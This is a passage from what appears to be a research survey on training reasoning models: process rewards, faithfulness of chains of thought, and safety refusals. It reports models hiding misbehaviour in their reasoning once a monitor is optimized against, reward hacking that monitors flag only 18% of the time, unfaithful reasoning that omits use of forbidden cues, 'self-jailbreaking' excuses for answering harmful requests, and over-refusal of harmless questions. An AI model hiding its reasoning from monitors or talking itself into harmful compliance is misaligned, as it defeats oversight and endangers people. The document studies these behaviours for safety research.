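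where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It was 0.82 for answer steps, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps.

Two judges can agree often and still have a low kappa. If each called 90% of steps good at random, they would agree 82% of the time, so 84% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.11. The kappa of 0.12 for reasoning steps is uncertain because those steps made up only a tenth of the audit. *PRO-Step* attributes the low kappa to the subjectivity of deciding whether a passage of thought adds anything useful, a difficulty that would affect anyone scoring a long chain of thought.

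A model can also exploit a learned step scorer during training. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore treats the main problem as how to add step scores while keeping the reliability of an answer check. The simplest approach is a weighted average of the step score and the answer score. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) sets up a comparison of step weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A response with the right answer but only half its steps judged correct would get 0.55 with a step weight of 0.9 and 0.95 with a step weight of 0.1. The steps are scored against a reference solution, so a valid solution that takes a different route could lose points.

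*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the problem of fluent but wrong solutions getting high step scores. It separates responses by whether the final answer was right, then subtracts each set's average step score. For example, if two correct responses score 0.5 and 0.7 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.8, the centered scores are −0.1 and +0.1 in both sets. The wrong responses no longer score higher on average than the correct ones, though the wrong response that scored 0.8 still ranks above the other wrong one. The centered scores also give GRPO a training signal when every response to a problem is wrong.

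### Scoring the full reasoning, a summary or the answer

In December 2025, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, compared three choices of text to score. Their aim was to reduce false statements in long answers. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with GRPO, and gpt-oss-120b acted as the judge. It split the text into individual claims and checked each against reference material that the model in training sometimes couldn't see. The reward was

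$$r = c - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}},$$

where $c$ is 1 if the reference supports every claim and 0 otherwise. The two penalties, each between 0 and 1, discourage garbled text and uninformative answers.

In the first version of the experiment, the judge checked every claim in the chain of thought. In the second, it checked only the answer. In the third, the model condensed its reasoning into a short summary, and the judge checked the summary.

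Scoring the full reasoning helped on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, but hurt on LongFact, which consists of open questions with no document. It also took much more compute. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge treated tentative or later-corrected steps as final claims, so the model lost reward for considering possibilities it then rejected.

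The all-or-nothing score would make this worse. If each claim independently has a 99% chance of passing, an answer with ten claims passes 90% of the time, but a trace with a hundred claims passes only 37%.

For the other two versions, these are the percentages of responses in which every claim was correct:

| Model | Text scored in training | FACTS Grounding | FactScore | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
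| MiMo-7B | Before training | 35.0 | 1.0 | 32.0 |
| MiMo-7B | Answer only | 82.3 | 21.2 | 43.0 |
| MiMo-7B | Summarized reasoning | 79.4 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 47.1 | 5.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 82.4 | 44.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Summarized reasoning | 79.4 | 44.2 | 73.0 |

FactScore, like LongFact, tests factual accuracy without a supplied document. Wang, Yang and colleagues preferred the summaries as the most balanced choice and wrote that answer-only scoring brought only marginal gains on FACTS Grounding and FactScore. The table contradicts this for FACTS Grounding, where answer-only scoring more than doubled MiMo's score and did slightly better than summaries for both models. FactScore and LongFact used only 100 questions each, so most of the differences between the two methods on those tests could be chance.

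The best evidence for training on summaries is the accuracy of individual claims on FactScore. Qwen3-4B got 75.7% of its claims right after training on summaries, compared with 52.2% after answer-only training. But MiMo did worse with summaries, getting 27.2% right compared with 32.7% after answer-only training.

Some of the improvement over the untrained models came from the trained models saying less. A refusal contains no false claims and counts as correct, and Qwen3-4B learned to refuse about 30% of the FactScore questions. The experiment is a reason not to have a judge check every claim in a chain of thought, but it doesn't settle whether a summary is better than the answer alone.

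### Rewards for using one language

Checking which language a trace is in requires much less judgement than checking whether it is true. DeepSeek introduced such a reward after reinforcement learning led its models to mix languages:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}.$$

DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning trace that are in the target language, so a trace with 700 of its 1,000 words in that language adds 0.7 to the total. If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct response with that trace gets 1.7, which is still more than the 1.0 for a wrong response entirely in the target language.

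DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people found the reasoning easier to read.

Nemotron-Cascade's penalty is harsher. If the prompt is entirely in English and any part of the response contains non-English tokens, including the reasoning, the response's score becomes the lowest in the batch minus 10. Consider again the group of four responses that score 2, 4, 4 and 6, and suppose that the best one mixes languages. If 2 is the lowest score in the batch, the best response's score becomes −8:

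| Response | Original score | Original advantage | New score | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1.41 | 2 | +0.30 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | +0.70 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | +0.70 |
| D, which mixes languages | 6 | +1.41 | −8 | −1.71 |

The new mean is 0.5 and the new standard deviation is about 4.97, so D's advantage is (−8 − 0.5)/4.97, or −1.71. Training now makes all of D less likely, including whatever made it the best answer.

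The penalty also affects the other responses. A is still the worst answer to the user's question, but training now makes it more likely. The gap between A and B shrinks from 1.41 to 0.40, so the group provides less information about answer quality. A larger penalty would change little, because lowering D's score also increases the standard deviation, which keeps D's advantage in a group of four from falling below −√3, or about −1.73.

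### Rewards that depend on length

Developers sometimes add a penalty for long reasoning to save time and compute. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, minus 0.01 per thousand tokens. Four correct responses of 2,000, 4,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens then get rewards of 0.98, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.94. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are still +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. On problems that the model always solves, even a tiny length penalty becomes the whole training signal.

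A length penalty can also make reasoning harder to understand. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a model that had to track coin flips. Under a length penalty, it started using abbreviations that made it ambiguous what it was tracking.

Reward models often favour longer responses. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found this tendency when it scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek tried to reduce this bias by keeping preferred and rejected responses at comparable lengths in the data for its helpfulness reward model.

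MiniMax found the problem harder to prevent. For tasks with no known answer, MiniMax's reward model compared each response with a reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1. It gave longer outputs higher scores regardless of the quality of the reasoning. MiniMax varied the lengths and sources of the reward model's training data, added examples designed to expose the bias, and changed the model's architecture. These measures often looked adequate before reinforcement learning but failed once it began, presumably because the model being trained kept producing new kinds of long response.

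MiniMax then monitored length throughout the run. If responses grew without a gain in task success or depth of reasoning, it recalibrated the reward model immediately. It also clipped and normalized the rewards so that extreme scores had less influence. MiniMax published no figures for the size of the bias or the effect of recalibration, so its account is better evidence that the bias exists than that recalibration corrects it.

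Length alone can't show whether a model is exploiting the reward. During MiniMax-M1's training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 68% to 80% as the average response to its problems grew beyond 20,000 tokens. The extra length was probably useful, because an automatic check scores the answers.

Even rewarding only correct answers can damage long reasoning. As MiniMax raised the limit on response length from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the later parts of responses sometimes became garbled. Wrong responses grew faster than correct ones and reached the limit first, so training on the last part of the text mostly made tokens less likely. MiniMax fixed this partly by stopping repetitive responses early and changing how it weighted long responses in the loss.

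Rewarding detail in the answer is also difficult. When Wang, Yang and colleagues added a reward for making as many claims as the untrained model did, answers became more detailed but were less accurate on all three factuality tests than answers from their other methods.

### Reasons for and against scoring the reasoning

From the start, researchers argued for scoring reasoning on grounds of safety as well as accuracy. Lightman and colleagues, quoted in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, say that rewarding reasoning steps is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning because it encourages the model to follow a process that people endorse. They also consider it inherently safer than rewarding results alone, which leaves the model free to reach them by any route.

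Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its whole reasoning trace, so a refusal in the final answer does little good if the trace contains instructions for making a weapon. This gives developers a further, strong reason to let a harmlessness reward cover the reasoning, as DeepSeek did. It doesn't apply to helpfulness, since a rambling trace can still lead to a useful answer.

Rewarding the reasoning can teach a model to stop writing down objectionable thoughts without changing what it does, as can filtering those thoughts out of SFT examples. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that including a chain-of-thought monitor in the reward can make a model more capable and better behaved under light optimization, but that under stronger optimization the model can keep misbehaving and hide it in its reasoning. Penalizing harmful text in the reasoning carries the same risk.

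The case for scoring the reasoning separately is therefore strongest where the text itself matters, such as when the concern is its language or dangerous instructions in it. The case is weaker where the text is used as evidence of something else, such as the model's intentions. Step scores fall in between. They can give credit for good work in mathematics, where a program can check much of it, but they are a poor basis for rewarding open-ended thought because agreement between judges is low.

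Keeping the reasoning out of the reward also takes care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models.

An answer-only reward also doesn't guarantee informative reasoning if the reward is flawed. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open-weight models with rewards that covered only the output but favored the wrong behavior, such as exceeding a stated word limit. The models learned this behavior but mostly continued to discuss the task as stated in their reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the reward.

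## Whether the written reasoning still reflects how the answer was reached

A chain of thought can be clear and end in the right answer without showing how the model reached it. Developers who want to rely on written reasoning need to know whether their training makes this mismatch more common. The evidence on open models conflicts, partly because researchers have measured different things under the name "faithfulness".

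### Faithful, readable and complete

Suppose a prompt asks a history question and adds that a professor favors answer B. The model would otherwise have chosen A, but it answers B and writes a paragraph about why the historical evidence supports B. The paragraph is readable, but it is incomplete because it leaves out the professor's opinion, and unfaithful because that opinion led to the answer. Conversely, R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was hard to read, but the model may have depended on every line of it.

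Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make the idea more precise. They write $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the chain of thought and $A$ for the answer, and ask for three properties:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning alone nearly determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, or $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
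- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A trace can have one of these properties without the others. The paragraph defending B is sufficient, since anyone who read it would guess B, but it may not have been necessary, because the model may have reached B before writing it. Establishing necessity requires changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes, which can't be done by reading alone.

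### Three kinds of test

The simplest test adds a hint to the prompt. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked models, for example, which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. A model that correctly chose the Mississippian was given the question again with a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is the Hohokam. If the model switched to the professor's answer, a judge checked whether it had written in its reasoning that the professor's opinion influenced it. DeepSeek-R1 had done so in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant built from the same base model. The test covers only hints that researchers think of and cases where the answer changes.

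A second kind of test alters the reasoning. For *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted a flawed argument at the start of the model's thinking and let the model continue. To pass, the model must explain any change of position, and the planted argument must change the position taken in either the later reasoning or the answer. Suppose the model normally answers 12 and the planted argument supports 15. The model passes if it carries on to 15, even though that answer is wrong, but fails if it continues to argue for 15 and then answers 12 without explanation. It also fails if it openly rejects the mistake and returns to 12, because neither its later reasoning nor its answer has changed. Most of the failures, however, were unexplained changes of position.

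Researchers can also remove steps, for example by deleting "23 − 20 = 3" from the reasoning for the cafeteria problem in the first section and checking whether the model still answers 9. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, delete one sentence at a time and define a trace's necessity as the share of deletions that change the answer. A low score can mean that the model did not rely on the written reasoning, but it can also mean that the problem was easy enough for the model to redo the missing step, or that the trace contained the same information twice.

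Two complete routes to the answer are enough to bring necessity to zero, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact. Basu and Chakraborty are therefore wrong to reply that a necessity of 0.1% would require an absurd number of independent routes, about a thousand.

These measures need checking against each other. Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions that included hints. When the hint changed the model's answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. A measure that tests whether the reasoning is necessary, by blocking the model's access to it, ranked the two models in the wrong order.

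### Conflicting results on open models

The largest hint test, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), gave twelve open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size explained very little of this variation, and the type of hint mattered more. Acknowledgement averaged 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer.

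The overall rate also depended on the scoring method. It was 69.7% with one judge and 82.6% with a combination of keyword rules and other judges. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh with the single judge and first with the combination. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, against 39% in an earlier study with less explicit hints. Percentages from different hint studies therefore can't be compared directly.

*RFEval* gives better evidence about training, because Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model. These are the percentages of cases that passed:

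| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| After SFT | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| RL without SFT | 58.7 | not reported |
| SFT, then RL | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Adding RL to the SFT model lowered the score by about 14 points in one model family and 10 in the other. Han and colleagues suggest that SFT trains the model to produce a coherent trace and answer together, while RL with verifiable rewards mostly scores the answer and the format. RL without SFT left MiMo's score almost unchanged, so RL does not always lower the score. The table's Olmo comparison also doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of the DPO stage before it, so RL may not account for the whole drop.

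A month later, Basu and Chakraborty reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested sixteen models, many of them closed, and called RL-based reasoning training the strongest predictor of faithfulness in their sample. Some of their necessity scores, in percent, were:

| Model | How the study labels it | Film-review sentiment | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | RL-trained | 88.3 | 87.5 |
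| DeepSeek-R1-32B | RL-trained | 39.8 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | RL-trained | 35.6 | 92.5 |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | Thinking without RL | 1.4 | 15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General-purpose | 0.3 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General-purpose | 10.8 | 3.6 |

The labels in the second column are unreliable. xAI has not said how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and the study classified it by its behavior in the tests, which makes the argument circular. The 32- and 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces, so they are examples of SFT. Young lists GPT-OSS-120B as RL-trained. With these labels corrected, the open models in the table do not support the claim about RL, and the clearest remaining case is o4-mini, a closed model. Small models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) averaged 55% on the same mathematics problems, far above most of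 the large ones, which suggests that the score partly measures how much help a model needs.

The two studies agree more on how the models compare than on the explanation. In *RFEval*, the 32-billion-parameter R1 model also scores well above GPT-OSS-120B, 64.2 to 27.5. But GPT-OSS-120B came second in Young's hint test, with 84.9%. A model can readily mention a hint and still depend very little on any single sentence of its reasoning.

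Both claims about RL could hold for different properties. RL might make a model rely more on its reasoning for hard problems and, at the same time, make it better at recovering from a planted mistake without saying so. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, offer some help in telling when reasoning matters. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL on 40 separate tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithms, and rewarded only the answers. To measure the causal importance of a trace with $T$ tokens, they cut it off after each token $k$ and made the model answer at once:

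$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k \,\|\, p_T).$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after $k$ tokens, $p_T$ is its probability after the whole trace, and JS measures the distance between the two. A score near zero means the answer was effectively fixed before the model started to reason. A second measure, close to sufficiency, tested whether another model reached the same answer from the reasoning alone as it did when also given the question.

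RL lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Rewarding the answer therefore seems to make the answer depend on the written reasoning when the model can't learn the task without it. This is consistent with high necessity on some problems and a fall in *RFEval* scores elsewhere, although nobody has run all of these tests on the same checkpoints.

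### How a reward can favor a plausible account

A reward model that scores the reasoning has only the text as input. It cannot check whether the text describes what led to the answer, so its score depends on how good the account looks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that a model rewarded for plausible-looking reasoning learns to write plausible reasoning, regardless of the underlying computation.

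Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a mathematics problem along with a "math book" that contained its solution, and told the model not to use the solutions. A response that uses the book and admits it loses reward for disobeying, while one that uses the book without mentioning it looks like honest work and scores highly. Choosing responses by their scores therefore favors written reasoning that leaves out the use of the book.

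The researchers then used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to make preference pairs and trained with DPO. They counted a response as unfaithful if the model answered correctly only when it had the solution and the response didn't mention using it. The rate of unfaithful responses rose from 24.8% to 27.2%. In a second task, where the model had to choose a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about professions, the corresponding rate rose from 13.7% to 20.8%. With a smaller reward model, the second rate barely changed, so the size of the effect depends on the reward model.

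Their remedy gives the reward model some of the missing information. They ran each prompt again without the solution or the profession. If the answer was correct or stereotyped only in the original run, they added a sentence to the response to note that it had used the forbidden cue before scoring it. After DPO on the new pairs, the rates were 23.6% and 12.3%. The method works only for cues that the developer knows about and can remove.

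Chua and Evans found a similar preference in GPT-4o, an ordinary language model. When they asked it to score pairs of responses that had both followed a hint, it favored those that didn't mention it. They suggest this may be why ordinary assistants, whose reward models usually read the whole response, did so badly in their hint test. The evidence is indirect because they had no access to the reward models that companies used.

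### Restoring what shorter reasoning leaves out

Training for short reasoning creates a different problem. The written reasoning becomes less complete because the model leaves out steps it can manage without. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in GPT-OSS-120B and tried to reverse it.

The researchers first trained the model for 200 steps with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for length. A judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage, meaning whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The overall score was the square root of the product of the two ratings. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average overall score fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 steps and to 3.480 after 200.

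A further stage of training then rewarded reasoning that is informative about the output. It used no correct answers and no feedback from a judge or monitor. For each prompt, it worked as follows:

1. The model writes $n$ responses. Each has a reasoning trace and an output $o_i$.
2. The software calculates how probable the model finds output $o_i$ after each of the $n$ traces in turn, including its own. Let $q_{ik}$ be its probability after trace $k$, so that $q_{ii}$ is its probability after its own trace.
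3. The reward compares $q_{ii}$ with the average over all $n$ traces, then divides by the output's length:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{q_{ii}}{(q_{i1} + \dots + q_{in})/n}.$$

4. Training caps the reward for the most informative traces in the group, so most of the pressure falls on the uninformative ones.
5. A separate penalty limits how far the output that follows a given trace can move from what the original model would have written. This makes it costly for the model to change what its reasoning means. The reward in step 3 updates only the reasoning tokens, and the penalty updates only the output tokens.

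Suppose there are four responses and the first response's output is a single token. The model gives that token a probability of 0.8 after the first response's trace, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is $\log(0.8/0.3)$, or 0.98. The reward would be zero if the output were equally likely after all four traces, whether because the first trace was too vague or because all four were excellent and supported the same output. The method therefore provides no training signal on prompts to which the model always responds identically.

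Starting from the 200-step checkpoint, this stage recovered 56.3% of the lost score on GPQA-Diamond, bringing the average back to about 3.66, and kept 80.2% of the saving in tokens. It recovered less of the lost score on MMLU-Pro (42.4%) and competition mathematics (23.6%). Two other judges, from Anthropic and Google, found similar gains on GPQA-Diamond when they scored traces from the same two models.

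Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that simply rewarding longer reasoning was competitive in this experiment, so the informativeness reward may have added little beyond extra text. The 0-to-4 score also measures what a reader can find in the trace, not whether the model used it. The researchers tested use separately by looking for passages that noticeably changed the probability of the final answer. The share of traces with at least one such passage rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

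A coding experiment gives the method stronger support. It used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that often wrote programs that passed only the tests it could see, and rarely revealed this in its reasoning. A monitor reading the reasoning caught 1.4% of these programs before the new training and 37.4% afterwards. For a control model trained to write equally long reasoning, the monitor caught only 3.9%. After the new training, the Qwen model also wrote such programs much less often, and its reasoning more often described the program it went on to write.

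### Rewarding faithfulness directly

Several groups have added a measure of faithfulness to the reward, with mixed results. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues rewarded either causal importance or sufficiency as well as correct answers. Rewarding either measure generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score just by restating the question in its reasoning, so they also scored the reasoning with such restatements removed, and the gains remained.

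Running SFT before RL also worked on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. The SFT used traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the answers. With 64 traces, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without SFT. This complicates the *RFEval* result, in which RL after SFT lowered faithfulness. But the models, tasks and measures all differ, and the small model had not previously learned to reason about the eight tasks.

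Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, rewarded reasoning that other models could follow. They cut each trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and had three "listener" models continue from each point. The reward was the number of continuations, out of nine, that reached the original model's answer, whether or not it was correct. The results for Qwen3-14B on ZebraLogicBench, a set of 3,259 logic puzzles, were:

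| Training | Accuracy | Changed answers that cite the hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 67.3 |
| Reward for correct answers | 38.3 | 65.7 |
| Reward for mentioning hints | 27.8 | 79.5 |
| Listener reward | 28.9 | 70.6 |
| Listener reward plus reward for correct answers | 33.5 | 66.3 |
| Listener reward, then SFT on answers only | 35.7 | 70.1 |

Rewarding hint mentions directly produced the best score on the hint test but the worst accuracy. The listener reward alone also made the model less accurate, and adding the two rewards together eliminated the gain in faithfulness. Separating them worked best, with RL for the reasoning followed by SFT in which only the answer tokens counted towards the loss. The gains are modest. The independent hint test matters here because a trace that others can follow is not necessarily the one the model relied on.

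Other attempts offer less evidence of success. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which directly rewarding a monitor's accuracy produced limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a yes-or-no signal gives little information about how the reasoning should change. Basu and Chakraborty rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model when deleting a step changed its answer. They report a higher average reward than other methods achieved, but do not report faithfulness after training. Such a reward could also discourage useful habits such as checking a result by a second method, because the model could then reach its answer with either method alone.

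Jia and colleagues change the training update but not the reward. In one version, the answer tokens can't draw directly on the prompt during the update, so whatever the model learns about answering has to pass through the reasoning. They report that, on arithmetic problems with hints and on code repair, their methods made shortcuts more visible in the written reasoning. In some settings, the models also became less likely to follow a wrong hint.

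## Making a reasoning model refuse harmful requests without weakening it

Training a model to reason can undo much of its earlier training to refuse dangerous requests, even if every reasoning problem is harmless. Safety training can restore the refusals, but it often makes the model worse at reasoning or makes it refuse harmless requests. Published methods reduce these side effects, but rarely both at once.

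### How harmless training weakens refusals

Training on mathematics traces more than doubled one model's compliance with harmful requests in Ren and colleagues' experiment, and other reasoning models show a similar loss of safety. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The ordinary assistants from which these models were trained gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60 to 95%. The loss appeared whether developers had used SFT, RL or both, and 1,000 training examples were enough to cause it.

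When asked directly, the models still labeled 95 to 99% of the harmful requests unsafe. But as in Ren and colleagues' experiment, their reasoning often included an excuse for the request, such as that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defenses. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, after the jailbreak prompts people write to get around a model's refusals. It accompanied between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, so other causes must explain many of them.

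Yong and Bach tested whether these excuses affect the outcome by finding two directions in the internal activations of s1.1-7B, one associated with complying and one with judging a request harmful. In 102 cases, they compared each excuse with a regenerated sentence that made no excuse. The excuses raised the compliance measure by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness measure by 2.9, while the regenerated sentences barely changed either. Strengthening the harmfulness signal after an excuse made the model refuse again. The excuses therefore seem to contribute to the harmful answers, at least in this model.

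Reasoning models are not always less safe. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared 32 open models under a range of attacks. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were consistently less safe than the models they started from, but the three safest models were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers credit reasoning and self-reflection. However, differences in the companies' safety training could also explain the ranking, and the R1-distilled models were less safe even though they also reason at length.

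### Harm in the reasoning and harm in the answer

Users can read an open-weight model's reasoning, so harmful content there matters even when the model refuses in its answer. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored reasoning and answers separately for 15 models, using about 41,000 prompts per model. Two AI judges rated each text from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, and an average score of 4 or more on any principle counted as a severe violation. The researchers call a severe violation in only the reasoning a leak, and one in only the answer an escape. In one leak, GLM-Z1-9B went through the practicalities of poisoning someone in its reasoning, then refused to help.

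Average severity was higher in the reasoning than in the answers for all 15 models, but the largest gap was only 0.028 points. The averages were close because most texts were harmless on most principles. Severe cases were rare and came mostly from three small models, two of them distilled from R1.

Scoring only the answers can also make safety training look more complete than it is. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called BSA, which assesses the safety of both the reasoning and the answer. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 on a safety dataset called STAR-1 raised its pass rate from 71.8% to 93.5% on answers and from 24.6% to 45.4% on reasoning.

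### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning ability models lose when refusals are restored after reasoning training. They fine-tuned three reasoning models, all built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, separately on two safety datasets, using 1,000 examples and five epochs each time. In DirectRefusal, the entire chain of thought is "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model considers the request at length before it refuses.

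The last column of the table gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful test requests that received a harmful answer, according to a moderation model. The other columns give accuracy on reasoning tests:

| Model | Safety training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen assistant | None | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | None | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
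| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | – | 55.6 | – | 50.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DirectRefusal | – | 40.4 | – | 6.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SafeChain | – | 54.5 | – | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | None | – | 49.5 | – | 29.5 |
| LIMO-32B | DirectRefusal | – | 34.8 | – | 1.2 |
| LIMO-32B | SafeChain | – | 41.4 | – | 30.5 |

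Short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they lowered s1.1-32B's average score on the three reasoning tests by 30.9 points. That left the model worse than the assistant it was built from. The other two models each lost about 15 points on GPQA.

SafeChain weakened reasoning less, but it was also much less effective at preventing harmful answers. After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B lost 7.1 points on average and still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original assistant. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer, while the R1-distilled model lost only one point, or two questions out of 198. SafeChain's traces came from a closely related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that familiar text does less damage, though it also did little to reduce harmful answers.

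The study has no control group trained on short answers to harmless questions, so it can't separate the effect of learning to refuse from the effect of learning to stop thinking. It used only SFT and did not measure over-refusal. It also uses a broad definition of harm, since its own example of a harmful answer is a Spanish translation of a swear word.

### Safety examples in the model's own style

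In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) follow up on the idea that unfamiliar text causes the damage. Before training, they have the model rewrite each safety trace and answer in its own words. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, they use the original text. They then train the model with ordinary SFT.

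They tried this on s1.1-7B with DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, a dataset whose traces include an explicit assessment of whether the request is harmful. In the table, "reasoning" is the average of four tests and "safe responses" is the average over three sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks. BeaverTails is the test Huang and colleagues used. The last column comes from XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

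| Training examples | Reasoning | Safe responses | Harmful answers on BeaverTails | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 | 100.0 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 | 49.8 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 | – |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1 | 49.2 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 | 4.8 | – |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 | 81.2 |
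| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 | – |

Rewriting recovered 30.2 points of reasoning accuracy with DirectRefusal but only 3.4 with STAR-1. All three models remained 9 to 16 points below the model with no safety training. In the R1-ACT rows, a model that looked almost perfectly safe on three tests gave harmful answers to 40% of the requests in a fourth, so relying on a single safety score is risky.

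Training on the original R1-ACT examples lowered the MMLU-Pro score to 4.3%, which is worse than guessing among ten options. The model presumably often failed to give a usable answer within its 5,000-token limit, so some of the drop in accuracy may not reflect a loss of reasoning ability.

The best result came from a variant of LoRA. Trained on rewritten DirectRefusal examples, the model scored 59.2 on reasoning and 98.7 on safety, with no measurable loss in reasoning. The matching run on the original examples had exactly the same scores on the three main safety tests as the untrained model. Training seems to have had no effect in that run, so we can't tell from it how much the rewriting contributed. It is still worth trying to reproduce the safety gain with so little loss in reasoning.

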